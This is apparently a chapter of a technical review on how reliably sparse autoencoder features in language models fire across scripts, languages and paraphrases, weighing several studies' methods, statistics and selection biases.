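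Templeton and colleagues also studied a code-error feature, which they first noticed when it fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. Several labels would fit that observation, so they tried to rule them out one at a time.

The feature was not specific to Python, since it also fired on similar bugs in C and in Scheme, a language that looks quite different. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. Nor was it limited to typos in code, because it also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, where every word is spelled correctly. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that many other features cover other kinds.

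Anyone who labeled the feature "typos" after seeing only the first example would have judged it seriously insensitive because it didn't fire on misspelled prose. But the feature probably responds to errors that break programs, including misspelled variables, and a misspelling in an email breaks nothing. The prose result is therefore evidence against the label "typos".

A similar test of a feature for addition keeps a function's name the same and changes what the function does. The feature fires on a function called "bar" when the code defines "bar" as adding two numbers but not when the code defines it as multiplying them, so the spelling of the name can't explain the difference. The feature also fires when "bar" does no arithmetic itself and only calls another function that adds.

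In both cases, Templeton and colleagues chose a small number of examples by hand. They also steered the model with the code-error feature. Raising the feature on a correct program made the model produce a false error message, and lowering it on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the bug. This supports the interpretation, but it shows how the feature affects the output rather than how many errors it detects.

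### Coffee, coffins and casks of other things

Outside researchers can't examine Claude 3 Sonnet, so Ronge and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. As a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they chose a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

The coffee feature fired on and around the words for coffee in an English paragraph about a barista, and in German and Japanese translations that native speakers had checked. It missed some specialist vocabulary, such as "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". It fired on "coffee" after a string of nonsense words, and on part of the misspelling "cappuchino".

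The researchers then adapted the 0-to-3 scale. They wrote four sentences for each grade and measured the feature's average response, which rose with each grade. This is closer to a sensitivity test than the original, because they chose the sentences for their content rather than because the feature had fired on them. But they used only 16 sentences, and their average leaves out tokens with zero activation, which hides the misses that a sensitivity test is meant to detect.

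Other features did much worse. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff". It fired on "coffin" but not on the paragraph about the barista, where "coffee" is a single token. A feature labelled for Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. A fourth, labelled for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". The word after "cup of" is usually a drink in ordinary text, so it took an unusual phrase to show that the label was wrong.

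The "coff" feature also shows why steering can't replace a test of when a feature fires. When Ronge and colleagues raised it far enough, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with several sentences about coffee. A tester who relied on that result alone would have taken it as confirmation of the label. But lowering the feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a prompt set at a funeral, which showed that the label was wrong.

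### Similar labels and fragile steering

Layer 18 alone has five features with coffee-related labels, and Ronge and colleagues tested whether the labels distinguish them. They wrote ten terms to fit each feature's description, such as "barista" and "latte art" for the café-culture feature and "Merlot" and "flat white" for the wine and coffee feature. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active of the five on the terms written for it.

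That happened for only two of the five. On a scale adjusted to make the features comparable, the wine-and-coffee feature scored 0.48 on its own list, while a feature for "coffee-related experiences" scored 3.38 on the same terms. The word lists may be partly responsible. "Morning ritual", "daily grind" and "refueling moment" don't mention coffee, so a feature that doesn't fire on them hasn't clearly failed. But the test suggests that small differences between labels mean little. Across all layers, the researchers found more than 150 features with coffee in the label. Three of them were all labelled "references to coffee", and they behaved differently too.

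A miss by a single feature is hard to interpret. If one coffee feature doesn't fire on a German sentence, a similar feature with almost the same label may be firing, and the labels don't reliably show which one a monitor should use.

Steering was sensitive to the layer and to the strength of the change. Raising a tennis feature slightly switched the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, hot tea at 6, and broken sentences at 8. Raising a feature for pigeons produced American robins.

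I'd put less weight on the details than on the general pattern, because most of these results rest on one generated text per setting. Even without steering and with fixed settings, the model continued "My favorite drink is" differently in two parts of the study. The soccer answer could be the same kind of variation. The fragility seems real, though, because the useful range of steering strengths differed a great deal between features. Some had an effect at a strength of 2, while others needed 10 or more.

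### "And" in six languages

Anyone with a reasonably good laptop can now run tests like these. *A Single Neuron for 'And' in Six Languages* describes one that used Gemma 2 2B and a public layer 12 SAE with 16,384 features. The developer ran 31 varied prompts, looked for features that fired on only a few different tokens, and noticed one that fired only on "and", "et" and "und". It fired on the word for "and" in all 24 new sentences in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, with activations from about 24 to 34 in the examples given. It did not fire on any of six sentences without a conjunction.

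"And", "et" and "y" have no letters in common, so a feature that fires on all three can't be following the spelling. The claim that it fires on nothing else needs more support. It had no false alarms in six sentences, but the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from zero to 39%. None of the six contained "or" or "but", so the feature might respond to conjunctions in general. The English, French and German words were also not a fresh test, because the developer had picked the feature for firing on them.

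All six languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. Russian, Arabic or Chinese would be a harder test, as would "&" or the misspelling "adn". The feature was one of eight candidates that fired on conjunctions, and only two of the eight didn't fire on the control sentences. The page's conclusion that the model keeps no separate representations for the English and French words goes well beyond this evidence, since one shared feature doesn't rule out others that are specific to a language.

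### What choosing a feature does to the evidence

The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that at least one SAE feature follows more than tokens, and the "coff" feature shows that a feature can have a sensible label without representing a concept. We can't tell from either example how often a randomly chosen feature would behave the same way.

A paper's examples of excellent multilingual features would look the same whether such features made up 0.1% of the dictionary or 90%. The largest Claude SAE has 12 million active features, so if just one in a thousand worked in every language, there would be 12,000 of them, far more than any paper could display.

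Bricken and colleagues call their detailed cases "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and Templeton and colleagues say that theirs are not meant to be representative. The selection also favours concepts that are easy to define, such as scripts, landmarks and programming bugs, over ones like deception, because a feature can't be checked against a concept without a clear definition. The Golden Gate Bridge is famous enough to have an article in dozens of languages, so its name probably appears in the training data in all of them, whereas "requests for help with fraud" has no such fixed name.

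The Claude study gives some reason to think that the showcased features are unusual. Features for Python syntax carried over somewhat to Java, a similar language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. When Templeton and colleagues wrote the paper, the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found of a feature that spanned many programming languages.

Ronge and colleagues criticize the field for showing its successes, but their own examples are biased toward failures. They went looking for failures and say they lacked the resources to be representative. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people want to rely on features for safety. That seems right for a monitor, where an attacker needs only one gap, but these failures can't be used to estimate how many features are bad.

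A fair estimate requires choosing features before knowing how they behave. Bricken and colleagues did something like this when one of them scored the interpretability of 162 sampled features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Like the automated label scores, these scores did not account for the instances a feature misses. Tian and colleagues later measured that property, called sensitivity, over thousands of features.

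## Translation and script experiments

In two 2026 studies using Serbian, Karne measured how much a change of language or alphabet alters the set of active features, and how often individual features stop firing. Both studies covered many features rather than a few chosen examples. Other groups have found some features that many languages share and others that belong to a single language.

### Why Serbian is a useful test

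Serbian speakers write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss, so "земљотрес" (earthquake) becomes "zemljotres". A tester can therefore change the alphabet, and with it the tokens the model receives, while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

Both Serbian scripts are also in everyday use. Software can convert Hindi into Latin letters, but the result is often a form that is rare in the model's training data, so a failure on it could come from the unfamiliar form rather than from the script. The Serbian scripts are probably not equally common, though. Karne's first study describes their use as nearly equal, while the second cites a 2016 estimate from Serbia's internet domain registry that Latin is more common than Cyrillic by about 70 to 30.

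### Thirty sentences in two scripts

For the first study, from March 2026, Karne assembled 30 short English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne translated them into Serbian Cyrillic with Google Translate, then used the conversion table to produce the Latin versions. A language model checked the translations, but no native speaker did. Poor translation hardly affects the comparison between scripts, because both versions have the same wording. But it could move a paraphrase's meaning further from the original's, which would make rewording look more disruptive than it is.

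Karne compared the sets of features active at the last token in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using three or four layers of each. Averaged across models and layers, the overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts.

Memorisation could explain some of this. If the training data contain the same text in both alphabets, a model could learn to link the two versions of a particular passage. Karne therefore also compared an original in one script with its paraphrase in the other, a combination that rarely occurs in training data. The overlap was 0.47, well above the figure for unrelated sentences.

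The averages hide a clear trend with model size:

| Mean overlap | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Original and paraphrase, both in Serbian Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, the similarity between versions of the same sentence in two scripts was only 0.08 higher than the similarity between two unrelated sentences. In the largest model, the difference was 0.44. More than half of the increase came from unrelated sentences becoming less similar, and the rest came from matching sentences becoming more similar.

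Karne's main claim is that changing the script disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does. This is true of the three larger models, but the two changes are about equally disruptive in the 1B model, and changing the script is clearly more disruptive in the 270M model. Each model has its own SAEs, so some of the trend with model size may come from the SAEs rather than the models.

### Three hundred sentences in three languages

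The second study, by Karne, also varies language and wording separately. It uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news reports, children's educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and each version comes with a paraphrase that native speakers checked and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma 3 27B and compared the active features in every layer, using SAEs with 16,384 features, of which about 20 are active at a time.

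| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet the features they activate overlap three times as much as the baseline. This is good evidence that many features respond to something beyond the written form. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower middle of the network and declines towards the output.

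The figure for language alone is probably somewhat high, because Serbian and Russian are both Slavic languages with many similar words, and the comparison uses the same alphabet for both. Karne didn't test a more distant pair, such as Serbian and Korean.

The order of the results is more reliable than the exact overlaps. An SAE with sixteen times as many features gave lower overlaps throughout, but the order of the changes was the same. The order also held for an SAE that lets more features fire. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different family of SAEs, the overlap between scripts was only 0.48, but changing the script still reduced overlap the least.

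Token counts explain very little of the difference between scripts. A Serbian sentence takes about five more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin on average, and the difference is much larger for some sentences than for others. But the size of this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

### How often a single feature misses

Karne also used the same sentences to test individual features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features.

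A feature had to fire on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase, so it was unlikely to be responding to an alphabet or a particular word. A language model also had to classify the feature's label as describing content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than a script, a language or a type of punctuation. This check removed about a third of the labels.

Karne then measured how often the features missed each of four other versions of the same sentence:

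| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features that had fired on a sentence's content in English and Russian failed to fire on its Serbian Cyrillic version more than a third of the time. The layer 53 figures come from 1,392 feature-sentence pairs across 555 features. The 95% interval for the Cyrillic/Latin ratio is 1.23 to 1.48, so the difference between scripts is unlikely to be due to chance. At layer 16, there was no detectable difference.

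A feature at layer 40 labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions have the same words in the same order, so a difference in meaning can't explain the miss. A user couldn't predict this miss from the label.

This single miss is hard to interpret. The label fits the sentence only loosely, because a visually impaired skier is more likely to be a Paralympic athlete than an Olympic one. Karne also read the features at the last token only, so this one could have fired on the word for "skier" and turned off before the end. And one sentence can't establish that the feature always fails to fire on Cyrillic. Some features in the study showed the reverse pattern. One labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious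 diseases in Cyrillic but not on the same sentence in Latin script.

The skier sentence is a fairly good match compared with some of the others. A feature labelled "mice" missed a Serbian Cyrillic sentence plainly about laboratory mice. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", missed a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands, a topic that has little to do with the label. Karne read 60 misses by hand, including 15 from layer 53. The labelled concept was clearly present in only five of those 15, so the 34.6% is not the rate at which features fail to detect the concept in their label.

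Better labelling wouldn't have prevented these misses. Two language models wrote labels for the same features, and the Cyrillic/Latin ratio at layer 53 was 1.35 with one set and 1.36 with the other. When Karne dropped the condition about content labels, the ratios hardly changed.

Smaller models did worse on Serbian. In the deepest layer that Karne tested in each model, with labels from the same labeller, the miss rate on Serbian Cyrillic was 58% for Gemma 3 1B, 37% for 12B and 30% for 27B. The 1B figure is imprecise, with an interval from 44% to 74%. On the English paraphrase, all three models missed 10% or less. Karne measured overlaps in other model families too, but miss rates only in Gemma.

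### Why the gap between languages is an upper bound

The average miss rate on Serbian at layer 53 is 30.1%, about four times the rate on English paraphrases. Part of the gap arises because Karne selected features that fired on an English sentence and a Russian one, which favored those two languages.

Suppose that every feature has the same 80% chance of working in any given language, and that a feature that works in a language also fires on paraphrases in that language. If a tester keeps only the features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian one, the miss rate will be zero on the English paraphrase but still 20% in Serbian. The features will look less reliable in Serbian than in English, even though we assumed they were equally reliable in both.

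Real features are less tidy than this, but the bias is in the same direction, so Karne treats the gap between Serbian and the other two languages as an upper bound. Selecting features by their response to Serbian and Russian, and then measuring misses in English, would show how much of the gap is real, but Karne did not run this test.

The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because neither version was used in the selection. In the imaginary case above, both scripts would have a miss rate of 20%, so the ratio would be exactly 1. The selection was also balanced by script, since one of the two selecting languages is written in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic. If anything, Serbian Cyrillic might have been expected to do better, since it shares an alphabet and many similar words with Russian, but it did worse. The ratio of 1.35 is smaller than the fourfold gap,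 but it is therefore stronger evidence on whether features follow content or written form.

### Does scarce training data explain the misses?

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model has seen most often. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and 0.2% to 0.27% for Serbian. If about 30% of Serbian text is in Cyrillic, Serbian Cyrillic makes up less than 0.1% of the pages. Miss rates at layer 53 rise in the same order, from English to Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic.

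The match is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, because the selection of features would put English and Russian ahead of Serbian even if training data had no effect. Only the order of the two Serbian scripts is free of that bias, so the explanation rests on a single comparison. Common Crawl is also a stand-in for Gemma's training data, whose make-up Karne could not examine.

Other causes could produce the same order. If the SAE's own training data contained little Serbian Cyrillic, its features could miss that script even where the model represents it well. Token counts might also matter more for individual features than for whole sets; Karne tested their effect only on overlap. Separating these explanations would take models or SAEs trained on known amounts of each script, or a test with many more languages whose shares of the data differ widely.

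Script frequency alone also doesn't explain why the gap grows with depth. Karne tentatively suggests that later layers return to particular languages and scripts as the model prepares its output. Translation experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* give this some support. They copy the last-token activation from a prompt that the model translates well to one with the same content that it translates badly, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, a copy at layer 16 could switch the output to English, even when it came from a prompt about something else. From layer 17, the copy also carried over the sentence's content. Switches to other languages mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24.

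The output language thus seems to be determined about two-thirds of the way through that model or later, and Karne's layer 53 is proportionally deeper still. At the end of a sentence, a late layer is already computing the start of the next one, which will normally be in the same script, so features there may depend on the script. But Karne's sentences were not translation prompts, so the two experiments can't be compared layer by layer.

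### Grammatical features shared across languages

Concepts such as "plural" and "past tense" make a useful comparison because they recur in many languages but have no fixed spelling even within one. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studies them in 23 languages, using texts in which linguists had marked the grammar of each word. It uses two models of similar size: Llama 3 8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built specifically to handle the 23 languages.

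For each concept and language, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the model's middle-layer activations. They estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's answer and kept the 32 most influential. Their test therefore measures a feature's effect on a decision about grammar, whereas Karne recorded only whether the feature fired.

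The lists of the most influential features for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was on the list for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was greater for concepts that occur in more languages, such as singular and plural. Lists for different concepts overlapped much less, by about 14% on average, so the features shared across languages were not just ones that respond to everything. Some concepts did share many features, such as "masculine" and "singular", which overlapped by 41%. This makes sense because a single word, such as the French "il", expresses both.

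Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features from the activations to test whether the classifiers depended on them. When they removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average performance of the Llama classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages reduced it to 64%. Most of the drop therefore came from losing a fairly small group of widely shared features, and features specific to one language could not make up for their loss.

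These results concern classifiers that the researchers trained, and the model may not use the same features when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a classifier had much less effect on the model's output, so they also changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising a single feature often changed present tense to past or singular to plural, usually without disturbing the other grammatical properties they measured. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and the researchers had to adjust the strength for each concept and language. Too strong a setting could produce nonsense.

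The study shows that several languages can share a feature, but not that the feature fires reliably in each of them. A plural feature could be among the 32 most influential in both German and Turkish and still miss a third of Turkish plurals. The SAEs were also trained on mostly English text, so they had little data from which to learn separate features for Turkish grammar. This may have made sharing look more common than it would with a multilingual SAE. Brinkmann and colleagues did check that their SAEs could reconstruct activations for other languages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

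Overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, even though Llama relies heavily on English. This is some evidence against a simple version of the training-data explanation, in which a smaller share of the data always means less overlap. However, Llama's training data is so large that it may contain plenty of German or Turkish even if their share is small. Grammatical patterns also occur in nearly every sentence, whereas a concept such as "Olympic athletes" may be rare in Serbian Cyrillic.

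### Features that belong to one language

Some features respond to a single language, whatever the text is about. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for them in Llama 3.2 1B, using texts in 15 languages. For every feature, they measured the share of tokens on which it fired in each language. Dividing these shares by their sum gives values q₁ to q₁₅, which add up to 1. The entropy of the values then describes how evenly the feature's activity is spread:

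H = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

H ranges from 0, for a feature that fires in only one language, to ln 15 (about 2.71), for one that fires equally often in all 15. To count as language-specific, a feature also had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in its language, and less than half as often in any other language.

Only 540 of about two million features met these conditions. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by at least nine languages were mainly in the early and middle layers. That fits Karne's finding that overlap between languages falls in the later layers. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, but its predictions in other languages changed little. The features therefore affect how the model handles a language and also indicate which language the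 text is in.

The small number does not show that concept features work across languages, because the method was unlikely to find one that works in just one language. A feature for dogs in Korean would fire on far fewer than 10% of Korean tokens, so the first condition would exclude it. The 540 features mark the presence of a language. The number of features that represent an ordinary concept in only one language is still unknown.

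A few of the 540 features have labels about content. One Portuguese feature is labeled "Brazil", a Thai one is labeled "Thailand", and two Korean ones have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But each fires in almost every text in its language, so none can be responding to that subject alone. The labels most likely describe the texts on which the features fire most strongly. Someone who used the Portuguese feature to find mentions of Brazil would get false positives throughout Portuguese text and probably miss most mentions in English.

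SAE features may also miss some of what a model represents about language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, 50 features could reproduce 91% to 95% of the difference between prompts for closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. For the switch to English, 50 features reproduced only about 50% of the difference at the two layers where the switch took place. Raising the selected English features at those layers did not make the model write English, although copying the full activation did. A different SAE might still have found a sparse description of the signal.

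### Romanised text

Evidence from romanisation, which means writing a language such as Hindi in Latin letters, seems at first to contradict the Serbian results. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) romanised sentences from many languages by computer. They then used the entropy method described above to identify the features associated with each language, once from the original script and once from the romanised text. The overlap between the two sets was usually below 0.3. The romanised sets also had almost no overlap with English, so the model was not processing romanised Hindi as a kind of English. Even removing the accents from the romanised text produced a largely different set.

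Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the feature overlap between normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Features associated with a language therefore seem to depend much more on its written tokens than on its sentence structure. Larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, also had separate sets of features for native and romanised script, although they handled romanised text better.

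Verma and colleagues' overlap below 0.3 and Karne's 0.73 could both be correct for the same model, because they describe different sets of features. Karne counted every feature active on a sentence. Verma and colleagues counted only those that are much more active in one language than in others, which excludes most features for meaning. Suppose 100 features fire on Hindi text in its usual script, of which 80 respond to content and 20 to the script. On the romanised version, the same 80 fire, along with 20 others that respond to romanised Hindi. The overlap is 80/120, or 0.67, over all features, but zero over the features associated with a language.

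The texts also differ in how natural they look. Converting by rule can produce spellings that few people use. For example, a program will typically write the Hindi word for "time" as "samaya", whereas Hindi speakers usually type "samay". Karne objects that Verma and colleagues' design therefore changes both the script and how natural the text looks. Serbian in Latin letters, by contrast, looks ordinary. Karne's objection is reasonable, but a monitor may still have to read romanised Hindi in whatever spelling people choose.

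Experiments on model activations without an SAE also suggest that content and script are partly separate. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts with romanised versions. Given a sentence's average activation in Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could hardly identify the script in the early layers but was almost always right in the late layers. They then added the average difference between the scripts at each layer to the model's activations. When they added a moderate amount, the model usually answered in the other script and the meaning was largely preserved.

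The same adjustment also moved the output into Latin letters for scripts not used to calculate it, including Greek, Thai and Cyrillic. Reversing the adjustment had less consistent effects, sometimes pushing Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai. The model therefore seems to distinguish roughly between Latin and all other scripts, and to be able to switch between them without replacing the content.

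Romanised forms can appear inside the model even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Researchers can convert the activations of an intermediate layer into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Using this method, *RomanLens* (2025) detected romanised words in the last few layers before the model generated the same words in their own script, though not for Chinese. Romanised Hindi is therefore less isolated in the model than Verma and colleagues' near-zero overlaps might suggest, at least when the model generates text. None of these three studies tested whether a content feature fires when the input is romanised Hindi.

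### How high overlap and frequent misses fit together

Karne's sentences in two scripts had an average overlap of 0.73, yet individual features missed Serbian Cyrillic up to a third of the time. Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the overlap is converted into a miss rate. If two texts each activate n features and have m of them in common, the Jaccard index is J = m/(2n − m). The share of one text's features that also fire on the other is then

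m/n = 2J/(1 + J)

Applied to Karne's averages, this gives approximate miss rates for all active features:

| What changes | Overlap | Features that still fire | Features that miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 84% | 16% |
| Wording | 0.63 | 77% | 23% |
| Language | 0.50 | 67% | 33% |
| Script, wording and language | 0.39 | 56% | 44% |
| Meaning as well | 0.13 | 23% | 77% |

Even the mildest change therefore switches off about one feature in six. The features that Karne tested individually are more reliable than average. When only the wording of an English sentence changed, they failed to fire 7% to 15% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 23% for all features. This is expected, since they had already fired on a Russian paraphrase, which a typical feature of an English sentence would do only slightly more than half the time.

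About 23% of the features active on an English sentence also fire on an unrelated Russian one, so some of the features that keep firing have little to do with meaning. The averages cover all 62 layers, but the highest miss rates come from a late layer, where the overlap between scripts is lower.

When one feature misses a concept, other features in the SAE's output may still represent it. Karne suggests that a more general feature may fire when a specific one fails. For example, "athletes" or "sport" might fire on the Cyrillic sentence about the skier instead of "Olympic athletes". Karne did not check which features fired instead. The sentences and code are public, so a tester could list the features that fire on the Cyrillic version of each missed sentence but not on the Latin one, and see whether their labels describe the same content.

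## Paraphrase experiments

Paraphrasing within one language avoids problems with rare scripts and poor translations. Karne's low miss rates on English paraphrases come from features that had already fired on a Russian version of the same sentence. Two other studies measured sensitivity over many features without selecting them this way. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, while *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* used paraphrases of the same text. The two studies reach different conclusions about what makes features less sensitive.

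### New texts written without a label

One way to test a feature is to ask a language model for texts that fit its label. If the feature doesn't fire on them, the label may be wrong. The mislabelled Dart feature in *SAEExplainer* didn't fire at all on texts written from its label. Another feature, with a label about third-person singular verbs, didn't fire on texts written to match it because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

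Tian and colleagues therefore left the label out. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts on which it fired, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating token. Ten were the feature's strongest examples, and five came from the rest of its activation range. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini for ten new texts that kept whatever the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In early trials, adding a label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

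One example is a watermelon feature. An excerpt describes a watermelon expected to sell for $600, and one of the new texts lists watermelon among the ingredients of a sorbet. Both texts contain the word "watermelon" despite their different subjects, so a feature that responded only to that word would get a perfect score. The method tests whether a feature fires on new examples of the same kind, and it tests whether the feature fires across different wordings only when the excerpts themselves vary in wording.

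The main experiment sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, and 2,061 of them passed two filters. Most of these scored well. Of the 1,347 whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 results may be due to chance. A feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. It would fire on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 times, so the 23 are almost certainly poor.

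The label score correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), and how often a feature fired had almost no correlation with it (−0.06).

A bad result could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check, annotators compared single texts with a feature's excerpts without knowing where each text came from. The texts were 62 new ones that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real excerpts and 16 texts written for some other feature. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real excerpts "indistinguishable" from the feature's excerpts, and called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. The comparison is rough, because with 24 real excerpts the 83% could plausibly be anything from 64% to 93%. But the annotators rated all 16 texts for other features as unrelated or weakly related, so they could tell a bad match from a good one. In most of the misses,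 then, the feature seems to have failed to activate on a suitable text.

Eight features had a label score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the reason may be that the new texts began with the word that was supposed to activate the feature. In about 30% of all the new texts, at most five tokens came before that word, and features failed to activate on these texts more often than on the others.

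### What the filters leave out

The 2,061 features are about a fifth of the original sample. The first filter removed features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens. The second removed many more, because features often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own excerpts. In the widest SAEs that Tian and colleagues compared, the second filter excluded 79% of the features.

The second filter removes features that miss their own examples when these are 20 tokens long, because such a feature's failure on a new 20-token text would not be evidence about that text. But the features that need a longer passage are probably the ones for broad subjects, tone or the course of an argument. A feature for the word "earthquake" would pass easily, whereas one for the aftermath of disasters might not. The 6% figure therefore describes fairly common features that respond to nearby text,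 and the rate among the other four-fifths is unknown.

For a collection of smaller SAEs, an appendix gives an average sensitivity of 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after it. The second number is almost identical for every type of SAE in the collection, so it may measure the shortened excerpts rather than the new texts.

The filters also complicate the comparison between SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. But the second filter removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, leaving about the best half of the smaller SAEs' features and the best fifth of the larger ones'. The real decline in sensitivity is therefore probably steeper. Tian and colleagues still found a decline when they changed the filter's cutoff and when they adjusted for how often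 features fire. They also found it in all seven kinds of SAE they tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, is a likely cause.

### Paraphrases of the same text

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* keeps the content of each text fixed and changes the words. Its definition of a feature's sensitivity is

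S = average over texts x on which the feature fires of P(the feature fires on x′)

where x′ is a randomly chosen paraphrase of x. S is thus one minus the miss rate.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, and 295 pairs remained after a manual check. The main comparison used about half of these pairs. The researchers grouped the features by how often they fire. "Rare" features are active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, "medium" features on 5% to 50%, and "common" features on at least half.

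| SAE | Rare | Medium | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 features, k = 32 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.998 |
| 12,288 features, k = 128 | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.956 |

According to the paper, scaling up harms rare features while common ones stay stable, but medium features lost as much as rare ones did. The larger SAE had only 24 common features, and their stability isn't surprising, because a feature that is active at least half the time will usually be active on a paraphrase too, whatever it represents.

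A feature that the study treats as "rare" can fire on one activation in 200, which is far more often than any earthquake feature is likely to fire. The study excludes all rarer features, about 8,800 of the roughly 11,900 that ever fired in the larger SAE, because there were too few cases to measure. Most of the features that people would want to label and use are probably among those excluded.

It matters even more that the study averages the model's activations over all the tokens in a text and gives the SAE that single vector, although the SAE learned mainly from the activations of single tokens. A feature that fires strongly on one word can disappear in the average. The averages of different texts also resemble one another. In one check of "rare" features, which fire on at most 5% of ordinary activations, those that had fired on a text fired on 69% of its paraphrases, but also on 45% of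 paraphrases of some other text. The rates would be quite different for a monitor that ran the SAE on every token.

Sensitivity also depends heavily on the texts and on training. The large SAEs that scored 0.585 scored only 0.467 on a separate set of 1,712 pairs. Training on 10 million tokens instead of 200,000 lowered the large SAEs' score for rare features from 0.793 to 0.585, a much bigger drop than the one from scaling up.

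### How a small change of wording switches a feature off

The two SAEs in the table differ in both width and active budget. To separate the two, the researchers trained SAEs with all nine combinations of three widths and three budgets, and averaged the results for rare features:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

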